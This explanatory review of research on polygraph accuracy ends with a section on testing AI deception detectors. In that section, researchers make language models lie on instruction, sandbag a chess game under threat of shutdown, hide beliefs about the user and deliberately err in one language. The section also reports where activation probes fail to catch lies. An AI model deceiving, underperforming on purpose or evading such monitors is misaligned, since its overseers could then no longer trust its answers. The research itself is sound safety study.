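- The researchers had evidence of who was lying that did not come from the polygraph charts.
- The study included both guilty and innocent people.
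- The report gave enough data to calculate accuracy, including the number of inconclusive results.
- The people who scored the charts did not know who was guilty.
- In an experiment, the researchers had assigned people to be guilty or innocent in a suitable way, usually at random.

These six requirements are modest. The committee accepted confessions as evidence of guilt, for example, so a field study could meet all six and still be affected by confession bias.

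Staff passed 102 studies to the committee, which used 57 of them to estimate accuracy. The National Research Council explains that the committee left out any study with fewer than five liars or fewer than five truthful people, because such small groups give unstable results. The rule is statistically sensible, but it would exclude the Israeli experiment on cheating policemen, in which only two liars took the test. It therefore tends to exclude the kind of experiment that comes closest to a real investigation.

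Committee members rated each of the 57 studies from 1 (best) to 5. Only 18% averaged 2 or better for internal validity, which is how well a study's design supports its own conclusions, and only 9% did for relevance to real polygraph testing. The National Research Council judged that few were good enough to win funding from the main US science agencies.

The committee decided against a meta-analysis because the studies differed too much from one another and there were too few of each type to adjust for the differences. Hardly any concerned screening, so a precise average would have had little bearing on the committee's main task. The committee instead described the spread of results and gave most weight to the middle half.

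### The accuracy figures

Fifty of the 57 studies took place in laboratories and seven in the field. The National Research Council calculated an accuracy index for each set of results.

| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of results | 52 | 7 |
| Polygraph tests | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median number of tests in a set | 48 | 100 |
| Median accuracy index | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Spread of the index | 0.81 to 0.91 (middle half) | 0.71 to 1.00 (all seven) |

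Under the committee's standard assumptions, an index of 0.86 means that an examiner who misjudges liars and truthful people at the same rate will be right about 78% of the time. An examiner who accuses only 10% of truthful people will catch about 60% of liars.

The share of liars caught varied widely between studies. It ranged from 43% to 100% in studies where about 10% of truthful people failed the test, and from 64% to 100% where about 30% did. Many of the studies were small, but the committee thought the differences were too large to be due to chance alone.

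It had little success explaining them. The concealed information test (CIT) had a slightly higher median index than the CQT (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger or better-designed studies did not give noticeably different results, and newer studies were, if anything, slightly less favourable to the polygraph.

The committee also checked whether accuracy rose with the size of the incentive, as Kircher and colleagues had found in their 14 experiments, but found no such link in its larger collection of studies. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's meta-analysis of 80 laboratory studies of the CIT did find higher accuracy when researchers offered money or tried to motivate people in other ways. The committee considered this suggestive but inconclusive, partly because many of those studies had not met its standards. Almost all the incentives were small, so neither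 comparison can show how accurate the tests are when someone faces prison.

### Why the committee thought both figures were too high

The laboratory and field medians are so close that the difference could easily be chance. The committee concluded that both most likely overstate accuracy in real investigations, though a defender of the polygraph could find it reassuring that two kinds of study with different weaknesses produced similar results. The committee thought the laboratory figures were too high because medical tests usually do worse in general use than in early trials, and the field figures were too high because failed tests lead to confessions.

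The case against the field figures is stronger, because the direction of the bias is clear and even a mild bias matters. Suppose the test errs equally often with liars and truthful people. If police establish the truth 1.5 times as often after a correct verdict as after a wrong one, an apparent index of 0.89 corresponds to a true index of about 0.81. If they establish it three times as often, the true index is about 0.62.

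The case against the laboratory figures is weaker. Theory gave no clear guidance, so the committee relied mainly on the comparison with medicine. That comparison is weak evidence about whether a skilled examiner, following the same procedure, would do worse with a murder suspect than with a student.

The two medians do give some support to the committee's view of the laboratory studies, though. If the laboratory median of 0.86 were also the true figure for real suspects, police would need to establish the truth only about 1.2 times as often after correct verdicts as after wrong ones to produce the field median of 0.89. Any stronger bias would mean that the test is less accurate with real suspects than with volunteers. The strength of the bias can't be determined from the field studies, because they generally did not report whether a confession followed from a failed test. Krapohl and colleagues'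 Army cases are some evidence that the bias is mild, since suspects who confessed had charts much like those of other guilty suspects. The field median is also only rough, because it comes from seven studies with widely varying results.

The committee did not estimate by how much the figures were too high. It advised against relying on the polygraph to reach an index of 0.90 in practice, and many of its members would have set the limit considerably lower.

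### What researchers knew about screening

All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, although four of them imitated screening by asking general questions after a mock crime. One of the four tested the method that the Department of Energy used to look for spies and saboteurs. In that study, the method had an accuracy index of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 78%.

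The committee thought those figures were biased. The researchers had told guilty volunteers to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them, so after failing someone, the examiner quickly learned whether the verdict was right. If the person did not confess, the examiner could look for an innocent explanation of the reactions, and the researchers removed some people from the study on that basis. This reduced the number of false accusations, but nobody looked for similar reasons to remove the liars the test had caught.

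Other simulations had worse results. In an experiment that Barland, Honts and Barger published in 1989, examiners missed 66% of the guilty volunteers.

The committee found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 people who applied for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. Examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which the researchers could partly check through public records and urine tests. The accuracy index was 0.81. But more than three-quarters of the applicants had lied about something, and the questions were far clearer than "Have you ever committed a security violation?" The committee expected screening for spies to be less accurate.

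In several of the screening simulations, examiners could tell that someone was lying but not which answer was the lie. This could mislead an investigation. For example, a spy might react to a question about foreign contacts and admit to a minor lapse that explains the reaction. The examiner might then be satisfied and never return to the question about espionage.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

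The committee's main objection to screening does not depend on whether mock-crime results carry over to real life. It imagined giving a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than anyone should expect, to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. In both groups, the test would catch 80% of liars at a strict threshold and 20% at a lenient one.

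| | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Guilty people who pass | Share of failures who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, strict threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Employees, lenient threshold | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |
| Suspects, strict threshold | 4,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 83% |
| Suspects, lenient threshold | 1,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 98% |

With the strict threshold, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. With the lenient one, it accuses few loyal employees and classifies 99.5% of all employees correctly, but lets eight of the ten spies through.

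The same test looks far better with criminal suspects because so many of them are guilty. If 5,000 suspects are innocent, a 16% error rate among them produces 800 false accusations, compared with 4,000 correct ones. Among the employees, the test produces almost 1,600 false accusations and eight correct ones.

Changing the accuracy index makes much less difference. If the index were 0.86, the median in the experiments, a threshold that caught eight of the ten spies would fail roughly 2,500 loyal employees. The index would have to be about 0.998 for half of the people who failed the test to be spies. So even if researchers settled the whole argument about mock crimes in the polygraph's favour, the polygraph would still not be a good way to find spies. The argument matters much more for criminal suspects, where the test has a realistic chance of being useful.

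Agencies seemed to be using lenient thresholds. The Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 tests (about 3%) in one counterintelligence programme produced significant reactions or important information. After the FBI discovered in 2001 that its agent Robert Hanssen had been spying for Moscow, it tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1% had unresolved results. The committee judged that if Hanssen had taken such a test three times during his 15 years of spying, it probably would not have caught him before he had done considerable damage.

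A strict threshold also has drawbacks. At one point the CIA had several hundred employees with unresolved polygraph results, and some could not do their normal work for years.

The committee was particularly worried that many of the officials it met believed passing a polygraph cleared a person of suspicion. In the example with the lenient threshold, an employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test and about a 1 in 1,245 chance after passing it. An agency that relaxes its other precautions because an employee passed may be less safe than one that never uses a polygraph. The investigators who lost interest in Aldrich Ames after he passed in 1991 made this mistake.

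The committee concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". It found that tests about specific incidents could identify liars among people untrained in countermeasures at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection".

The review accepted that screening may still have some use, since people who believe in the polygraph may admit things they would otherwise hide, and the prospect of a test may deter some from spying. But a fake machine could have the same effects if people believed in it. The National Research Council advised agencies that keep the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors treat a suspicious mammogram in a similar way, but they can follow it with a biopsy, whereas agencies have no more accurate lie detector to use.

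The National Research Council also warned that effective countermeasures, in the hands of trained spies, could seriously undermine whatever value screening has.

### Experiments that nobody had done

A field experiment would randomly vary some part of real polygraph testing and measure the effect. The committee found none in the literature on polygraph accuracy.

In the most rigorous version of the review's design, researchers would randomly choose some real examinees and swap their charts for someone else's without telling the examiners. The agency would file the results without acting on them. Over the following years, researchers would investigate all the examinees in the same way to find out who had lied. Since nobody would have seen the results, they could not prompt confessions, so the experiment would avoid the main bias in existing field studies.

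Such an experiment would be hard to carry out in an agency with few spies. If 1 employee in 1,000 were a spy, a trial with 10,000 people would have about five spies in each group, and researchers might never identify them all. The experiment would be much more practical with criminal suspects, although police would have to give up using the results to press for confessions.

The committee also proposed studying whether screening deters security violations. Agencies retest some employees more often than others, so researchers could compare how many confirmed violations each group commits. Fewer violations among employees who expected a test soon would be evidence of deterrence, regardless of how accurate the charts are. But the groups might differ in other ways unless the agency chose the intervals between tests at random.

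To settle the dispute over stakes, researchers would have to run an experiment in which they decide at random who will lie and everyone has a great deal to lose. The committee doubted that anyone could run such an experiment. People assigned to lie would probably drop out more often than people assigned to tell the truth, just as most of the cheating policemen avoided the polygraph.

### Who paid for the research

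Most of the money for polygraph research in the United States came from agencies that used the polygraph. The Defense Department's Polygraph Institute trained examiners, developed new uses for the test, and funded studies of whether the test worked. The committee called this an obvious conflict of interest. Researchers who depended on the institute could expect it to welcome evidence of high accuracy more than evidence that people can beat the test.

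The committee also heard allegations that employers had stopped researchers from presenting their work, withdrawn an embarrassing report, and removed people from their jobs because of what they found. One researcher reportedly had to take his name off a journal article. Most of these allegations dated from the early 1990s, and the committee did not investigate whether they were true.

The committee had trouble getting information. Two agencies did not supply unclassified research reports that other publications had cited. A Johns Hopkins University laboratory that had developed a computerised scoring system withheld the details needed to check its claims. Several members and staff obtained security clearances to read secret research on countermeasures, but officials then told them that no completed studies existed at that level of secrecy.

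If agencies had buried unfavourable results, the surviving studies they funded should show better results than independent ones. The committee made a rough comparison and found little difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the committee could not always tell who had paid for a study, and many researchers outside the agencies had close ties to them. It recommended placing much of the future research under an organisation that neither uses lie detectors nor trains people to use them.

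### What agencies did next

Congress had told the Department of Energy to design a new polygraph programme that took account of the review's findings (Congressional Research Service, 2005). At first the department chose to reissue its old policy. The physicist Bob Park criticised this decision in an April 2003 column, which the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org reposted in *Polygraph News* (2003).

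The department changed course that September, when its deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, cited the review and proposed reducing the number of people who might have to take a test from more than 20,000 to about 4,500, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). A smaller programme would falsely accuse fewer people, but it would not reduce the risk to each innocent person tested. Most failed tests would still be false alarms unless spies were far more common among the remaining 4,500.

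The Defense Department was considering more screening. In its polygraph report for fiscal year 2002, it said it might ask Congress to lift the ceiling on the number of tests, as *Polygraph News* also reported.

In February 2015 the US intelligence agencies adopted a policy that allows them to use polygraphs to investigate whether their staff have leaked classified information. *A review of the polygraph* explains that these tests must follow federal standards, which means using the CQT. Officials were still using polygraphs to look for the source of a leak in 2026, when the Pentagon tested about 50 Joint Staff members, according to Loving.

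In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment found no acceptable research on testing large groups after an incident, although the Defense Department had occasionally tested up to 80 people this way. FBI rules at the time prohibited "dragnet-type screening" of large numbers of suspects.

Suppose one person in a group of 50 leaked the information, and the test is as accurate as the one in the committee's example. With the strict threshold, the leaker has an 80% chance of failing, but about eight innocent people will probably fail too. Someone who fails has only about a 9% chance of being the leaker.

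## The dispute since 2003 over whether laboratory results carry over

Supporters and critics of the comparison question test (CQT) both claim support from the National Academies review. Supporters cite its accuracy figures, and critics cite its reasons for distrusting them.

### The critics' position

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar set out the critics' case in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). They reviewed the research published since 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little, so the committee's main conclusions still stood. They argue that the CQT rests on weak theory and poor research, and that it does better than chance but has an unknown error rate. Iacono had already written in 2001 that the literature could not provide a satisfactory error rate.

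They also accused supporters of misrepresenting the review by citing it as evidence that the CQT is at least 90% accurate. A milder misreading is still common. In the CREST debate, Grubin said the committee had reported 80% to 90% accuracy for single-issue tests, and Vrij, the sceptic, repeated the range. But the committee's medians on the accuracy index correspond to only about 78% and 81% correct verdicts under its standard assumptions, and the committee thought even those figures were too high for real investigations.

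Critics give little weight to experiments, because volunteers have so little to fear, or to field studies, because of the confession criterion. That leaves almost no data for calculating an error rate. Honts and his colleague Steven Thurber objected to this position in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). They wrote that the critics had once supported field studies that met certain conditions, and rejected all field studies only after ones designed to meet those conditions found high accuracy in 1988.

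This complaint would be serious if no result could satisfy the critics, but Iacono and Ben-Shakhar welcomed paired testing as a new method, although they rejected its first results. Confession bias is also a real problem, no matter when the critics began to stress it.

### How a coin toss could look accurate

The critics' best-known argument is a thought experiment Iacono published in 1991. He imagined 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph test no more accurate than a coin toss. Police test the guilty suspect first half the time, and test the second suspect only if the first one passes. One in five of the guilty suspects who fail confesses, and nobody else does.

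| | Take the test | Fail | Confess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects tested first | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| Guilty suspects tested after an innocent one has passed | 200 | 100 | 20 |

A researcher who relies on confessions will find 60 guilty suspects, all of whom failed. The 60 confessions also clear 60 innocent suspects, but only 20 of these took the test. All 20 passed, because if one had failed, police would never have tested the guilty suspect in the same case. The researcher therefore has 80 charts, all with correct results, even though the test is wrong half the time.

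Honts and Thurber listed nine assumptions behind this result and disputed most of them. They argued that crimes seldom have exactly two suspects, and that police usually test the others even after one fails. Some guilty suspects pass and confess later, perhaps in a plea bargain, and some innocent people confess falsely. Police also have other evidence. They also called the figure of one in five arbitrary, since more than 90% of failed tests in one US Defense Department programme led to relevant admissions.

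Unlike some of the other assumptions, the confession rate does not affect the apparent accuracy. If 90% of the guilty suspects who failed confessed, the researcher would have 360 charts instead of 80, and all of them would still be correct.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that police stop testing after the first failure. If they tested everyone, 80 guilty suspects would fail and confess, but half of the 80 innocent suspects in the same cases would also fail. The test would seem to catch every liar and clear only half of the innocent. Patrick and Iacono's blind scorers had similar results with Canadian suspects, catching 98% of the guilty and clearing 55% of the innocent, although a test that really caught nearly all liars could produce the same figures. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's 2019 review included two simpler versions of the thought experiment in which police test everyone.

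Honts and Thurber also looked for evidence that the CQT does better than chance. They cited a 2013 study by Bonpasse of 215 people whose cases had involved polygraph tests and whose convictions courts later overturned. Before trial, 23 of these innocent people had failed a test and 44 had passed one. If the test did no better than chance, about half should have failed, and probably more, because failing a test makes a wrongful conviction more likely.

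These figures are evidence that the test does better than chance, but they give a poor estimate of its accuracy. A defence lawyer can keep a failed test secret and publicise a passed one, so researchers may never hear of some of the failures. Even at face value, 23 failures among 67 innocent people is a false positive rate of 34%.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar accept that the test is better than chance. Their thought experiment is meant to show that a high accuracy figure based on confessions is compatible with almost any true accuracy. Evidence that the true accuracy is above 50% doesn't establish whether it is 65% or 90%.

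### The 2021 meta-analysis

Honts, Thurber and the polygraph examiner Mark Handler then tried to answer the critics with a much larger collection of studies. They looked for every English-language study of the CQT that concerned specific incidents and reported enough data. They included studies that earlier reviewers had considered substandard, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing favourable ones. Their 138 datasets contained 11,053 verdicts, and 59 had appeared too late for the National Academies committee to use.

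The detection efficiency coefficient was 0.69 overall, 0.64 for experiments and 0.76 for field studies. Honts and colleagues concluded that the test works in much the same way in both settings and that experiments somewhat underestimate its accuracy with real suspects.

They combined the 11 studies closest to the median. In these, the test was inconclusive for 10% of guilty people and 18% of innocent ones. Among the rest, the verdict was right for about 92% of the guilty and 79% of the innocent. They then considered a group in which 66% of people are guilty, roughly the share of defendants in US state courts who plead guilty or are convicted. In that group, failing the test raises the probability of guilt from 66% to 90%, and passing lowers it to 19%. Typical studies with real-world stakes gave almost the same results (93% and 21%), so the gap between laboratory and field made little difference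 to how informative a verdict was.

Individual studies varied widely around the average, with coefficients from 0.10 to 0.99. Honts and colleagues attributed about 93% of this variation to real differences between studies rather than chance, but acknowledged that the features they had examined did not seem to explain it. Two studies therefore often differ by much more than the average difference between laboratory and field.

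Honts and Handler are licensed polygraph examiners who conduct tests and testify as expert witnesses, and Handler edits the American Polygraph Association's journal. They disclosed these ties, and Thurber reported no conflicts. Honts and Handler also classified the studies, but it is usually obvious whether a study was an experiment and whether it offered a reward. When they classified 97 datasets independently, they agreed 98% of the time on both points.

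There is more dispute over which journals deserve trust. Studies in peer-reviewed journals had a higher average coefficient than the others (0.71 against 0.64). Honts and colleagues counted the American Polygraph Association's journal as peer-reviewed, but Iacono and Ben-Shakhar wrote that it is not a peer-reviewed scientific journal and has never had a scientist as editor. Honts replied that other scientists had reviewed a paper he published there as early as 1983, and that the journal has reviewed all its articles since the early 2000s.

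### Whether higher stakes explain the gap

Honts and colleagues attribute the gap between laboratory and field to motivation. They sorted the studies by what people could gain or lose, and accuracy rose at each step:

| What depended on the result | Datasets | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (experiments) | 26 | 0.61 |
| A reward or similar incentive (experiments) | 57 | 0.66 |
| Real-world consequences (field studies) | 50 | 0.76 |

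They describe this relationship as positive, continuous and linear, and argue that it contradicts the critics' claim that real suspects behave fundamentally differently from volunteers. It would also extend the 1988 meta-analysis's finding that accuracy was higher when incentives were better.

But the first step in the table compares experiments with other experiments, and the difference there was not statistically significant. The second compares experiments with field studies, because the studies with real-world consequences were the same studies as the field studies. Anything else that distinguishes field studies, including confession bias, would raise the coefficient at the same step as the stakes. A straight line through only three categories can't separate these explanations.

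The result within experiments doesn't prove that stakes are unimportant either. The average for experiments without an incentive could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.68, so incentives may still have a moderate effect, and the incentives were again small compared with the threat of prison.

The type of volunteer may matter more than the reward. Among experiments, the average coefficient was 0.60 for students, 0.68 for people from the general community and 0.56 for people recruited through their work. Honts and colleagues report that the difference was not significant, although their test statistic (6.91 for three groups) would pass the usual 5% threshold. If the difference is real, it doesn't fit the simple idea that less artificial samples give better results, because the average was lowest for people recruited through work.

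The experiments without any incentive count against the theory that the CQT depends on fear of detection. Honts and colleagues point out that the test still separated liars from truthful people quite well in these experiments, so strong fear can't be necessary. They prefer theories based on attention or mental effort, in which higher stakes make each person concentrate more on the questions that matter to them, but they acknowledge that nobody has designed studies to test these theories with the CQT.

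They don't think the missing explanation is a reason to stop using the test, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without fully understanding how it worked. In the CREST debate, Vrij compared the CQT with an airport scanner, arguing that if nobody knew how the scanner worked, nobody would know which dangerous materials it missed.

The comparison with aspirin is a good defence of using a method that has been shown to work in the conditions where people use it. Doctors can observe whether a patient's headache goes away, but examiners who use the CQT usually can't find out whether their verdict was right. Without reliable field results, a tested theory would be the main basis for predicting whether laboratory accuracy carries over.

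### How much bias would produce the gap

A small bias could produce the gap. Suppose a study has equal numbers of guilty and innocent people, no inconclusive results and the same error rate in both groups. A coefficient of 0.64 then means that 82% of verdicts are correct, and a coefficient of 0.76 means that 88% are. This calculation is not in the meta-analysis.

Suppose the test is as accurate with real suspects as it is in experiments. Out of 1,000 suspects, it is right about 820 and wrong about 180. Police later establish the truth in 48% of the cases it got right and 30% of the cases it got wrong.

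| | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 suspects | 820 | 180 | 82% |
| Suspects whose guilt or innocence police establish | 394 | 54 | 88% |

Researchers can study only the cases in the second row, so they will report 88%. The gap is this large even though police were only 1.6 times as likely to establish the truth after a correct verdict as after a wrong one.

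If this bias affected only guilty suspects, it would have to be stronger. The test would have to appear correct for 94% of them instead of 82%, so police would have to establish guilt about 3.4 times as often when a guilty suspect failed as when one passed. In the National Research Council's imaginary city, guilty suspects confessed three times as often after failing as after passing.

The conclusion depends on how strong the bias is. With no bias, the field figure would be right and experiments would underestimate accuracy by six percentage points, as Honts and colleagues believe. If police were three times as likely to establish the truth after correct verdicts as after wrong ones, in both groups, the true figure for real suspects would be about 71%, well below the laboratory figure. Bias could therefore explain the gap, but the calculation doesn't show that it does, because nobody knows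 the actual ratio. Krapohl and colleagues' study of US Army cases is some evidence that the bias from confessions is mild.

Inconclusive results could also explain part of the gap. With equal groups, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1983 averages give a coefficient of 0.57 for experiments and 0.68 for field studies, a gap almost as large as the one in 2021. Without the inconclusive results, which were much more common in the experiments, the coefficients are 0.66 and 0.70. If the newer studies differ in the same way, some of the apparent advantage of field tests comes from examiners reaching a verdict more often.

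### What Honts and Thurber say about bias

Honts and Thurber have argued that if confessions inflated field results, field studies should show much higher accuracy than experiments. In 2019 they cited an early version of their meta-analysis, presented at a conference that March, as evidence against Iacono because it found no detectable effect of setting or motivation on accuracy. The final version found higher accuracy in the field, which they attributed to motivation.

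This weakens the original argument, because the difference is now in the direction that confession bias predicts. But Honts and Thurber had said that a bias large enough to make a worthless test look good should produce a dramatic difference, and 0.12 is not dramatic. The result is easily explained if field studies somewhat overstate the test's accuracy, but it is hard to reconcile with a test that performs at chance level in the field, unless the experiments are also badly misleading.

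Honts and colleagues' best evidence comes from studies that do not rely on confessions. The two studies of paired tests, which estimate accuracy from suspects who contradict each other, had coefficients of 0.72 (Mao and colleagues) and 0.80 (Ginton), compared with a simple average of 0.71 across field studies. They argue that these two coefficients should have been much lower if confessions explained the high figures in other studies.

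This is a reasonable test of the bias, but it involves only two studies, and the verdicts within each pair may not have been independent. Ben-Shakhar and Iacono still rejected Ginton's estimates in 2021. Honts and colleagues say only that the comparison does not support the critics, and that paired testing has not solved the problem of establishing who lied.

They end by asking readers to choose between two explanations: either the CQT is an imperfect but useful test, or it performs at chance level in the real world and journals published 42 misleading field studies through dishonesty or incompetence. Confession bias is a third possibility. It requires no dishonesty, and peer reviewers who notice it can't supply the missing cases.

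### The exchange since 2021

The two sides' positions have changed little. In his 2024 review of the fifty years since Lykken's first critique, Iacono wrote that polygraph theory and the research supporting it still rest "on shaky ground". He wrote that academic criticism had hardly changed how examiners work, and he blamed unwavering government support.

Some practitioners treat the meta-analysis as conclusive. *Does the polygraph work*, an article on a British polygraph trade site, lists the dispute between field and laboratory as settled "in favour of the field" and calls the paired-test results a "decisive" answer to the confession problem. Honts and colleagues are more cautious, calling the similarity of methods across field studies "clearly a weakness" and saying they have no illusions that their analysis will resolve the conflict.

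New studies do not appear to have supplied the missing evidence. None since 2021 seems to have randomly varied whether people faced serious consequences, with independent knowledge of who lied. The American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2022) includes a field assessment of automated test presentation and a mock-crime paper by Honts and Reavy with the same title as their 2009 report. Researchers also still use staged thefts to evaluate newer technology. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a professional examiner gave participants a concealed information test about a mock theft. This is a fair way to compare two instruments because everyone faces the same situation. But it doesn't show how accurate either would be with a real thief, and a concealed information test can't settle an argument about the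 CQT.

### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that the CQT does better than chance, makes mistakes and should not settle whether a person is guilty. Honts and colleagues would still let courts hear the results under strict rules. They recommend New Mexico's, which require anyone who wants to use a polygraph result in court to disclose all the charts, a recording of the examination and every other polygraph test the examinee took. *Lie Detection*, a review of many methods in a psychology journal, reports that physiological methods do better than people judging by behaviour alone but remain well below the standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

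Both sides also agree that accuracy figures from tests on specific incidents do not automatically apply to screening. Honts and colleagues excluded broad pre-employment tests from their analysis. In the CREST debate, Grubin and Vrij both said screening is less accurate, though for different reasons. Vrij blamed vague questions. Grubin said the questions can be quite precise, but that an examiner who asks about three issues has only three reactions to each, compared with nine in a test about one issue. He still thought accuracy was probably around 80%. Vrij replied that no peer-reviewed research supports that figure, but that he would reconsider if several good studies did.

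Honts and colleagues accept that trained people can beat the CQT in experiments, and that nobody has reliable figures on how often suspects try or succeed in real cases. They also agree with Iacono that examiners often use the test to obtain confessions. That use could affect whether laboratory results carry over, because an agency that mainly wants confessions may set its thresholds very differently from a researcher.

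Honts cited an FBI official's testimony in a 2016 criminal case that the bureau was far more concerned about missing liars than about accusing innocent people, and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Using government data, Honts estimated that only 17% of innocent people tested under this policy would avoid interrogation, while the other 83% would risk confessing falsely. In the typical studies in his meta-analysis, by contrast, roughly two-thirds of innocent people passed outright. The polygraph could work equally well in both settings and still produce very different results for innocent people.

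Examiners in the field also vary more than those in research samples. Only 26 of the 50 US states license them, and many examiners have not attended an accredited school. Honts and colleagues would like universal licensing and binding standards but think these are unlikely. Experiments may overestimate how accurate the average suspect's examiner is, even if they slightly underestimate how accurate a competent examiner can be with a real suspect.

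## Testing AI deception detectors on models made to lie

AI researchers have few confirmed liars on which to test a lie detector, so they create some, as psychologists do when they stage mock crimes. These liars are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A capable model could pursue a goal its developers never intended and hide it by behaving well whenever they test it. A reliable detector might reveal the goal before the model acted on it.

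To evaluate a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody has enough examples of the most dangerous kind, strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Models often say false things, but many of these are honest mistakes, and apparent deception in real use is hard to label.

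### Three ways to make a model lie

The simplest way to make a model lie is to tell it to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, used 64 different instructions to lie and 64 to be honest. Half of the lying instructions also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. They kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie, which suggests that it knew the answer.

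Researchers can also give a model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one widely used scenario, a model acting as a stock trader receives inside information. If it trades on the information, its boss asks whether it had any. In a study by the AI company Anthropic, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues created 12 such settings. In one, they told a chess-playing model that exceeding a certain rating would lead to its permanent shutdown. They then checked whether it chose a worse move than it could find without the threat, and whether it stood by that move when questioned.

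The third way is to train a model to hide something. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in the laboratory. Cooney and colleagues made 13 of them from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. For each one, they wrote a description of the hidden behaviour and had another model generate about 2,000 questions that would bring it out or test its limits. The original model answered these questions with the description in front of it, and a third model edited the answers for consistency. The researchers then trained the original model on the edited answers, leaving out the description, so that it would behave the same way without it.

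One of these organisms treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine grammar when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but answers no when asked whether it knows the user's gender. Another organism deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English but does its best in other languages. Both explain what they are doing in their chain of thought, the written reasoning that many recent models produce before they answer.

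A few researchers use existing models instead of building one to deceive. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests detectors on heavily censored Chinese models.

### How the detectors work

One kind of detector is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the first model lied. The task is much easier if the judge can also read the first model's chain of thought, where it may have written that it intends to lie. In the institute's study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro rated each conversation from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a lie. The researchers hid the first model's background instructions from the judge so it could not see an order to lie.

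Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced another detector in 2023. It follows a suspicious statement with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and records how much more probability the model assigns to "yes" than to "no" for each one. A statistical classifier learns which patterns of answers tend to follow a lie.

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum of these numbers, that researchers train on examples of honesty and deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known one in 2025, trained on simple factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive.

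Researchers can also ask the model whether it lied. Since it may lie again, Cooney and colleagues trained the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no. The probe's training examples include models that confess to a lie and models that deny it.

AI researchers usually call the accuracy index AUROC. An index below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate honest statements as more deceptive than lies. Many studies also report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

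Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which is easy to set incorrectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code had set the threshold using individual word fragments instead of whole answers. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught in a role-play test from 96% to 73%.

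### Lies unlike those in the training data

Nobody can train a detector on a hidden goal they don't know about, so a useful detector has to recognise lies that differ from its training examples. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to measure this, using tests that contain several kinds of lies by open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Cooney and colleagues report that both probes and the unrelated-questions method had a balanced accuracy close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

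Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained new probes, partly on a separate collection of lies, and tested them in four of the settings. The table shows the accuracy index of their basic probe on a Mistral model. The last column shows the index for a probe trained on lies from the setting it was tested in.

| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
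|---|---|---|
| What it is, for example by claiming to be human | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question that could help someone do harm | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The two columns are not exactly comparable, because the probe in the last column read the model's activity after a follow-up question. Its high scores still show that, within a setting, the model's internal activity usually differs between honest and lying answers. But that difference changes from one setting to the next. Reading a deeper layer of the network helped in the first two settings and hurt in the third. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best option in any setting.

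The 0.14 in the last row is far below chance. Kretschmar and colleagues had already found an index of 0.12 in the same setting with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so the result is not limited to one model. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way from a plain fabrication. Another possibility is that the probe learned to detect something that usually accompanies lying rather than lying itself.

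Hopkins and colleagues suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they learned from artificial lies instead of lies that models had produced themselves. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in their 12 settings. They then further trained Google's Gemma 3 to say whether it had lied, using half of the kinds of lie for training and keeping the other half for testing.

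Gemma's accuracy index rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it was trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, hardly better than asking the model without this training. Adding more kinds of lie to the training did not help. A detector trained to recognise one false denial of ability did well on the chess setting, where models also understate their ability, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the detectors had learned the surface features of each setting.

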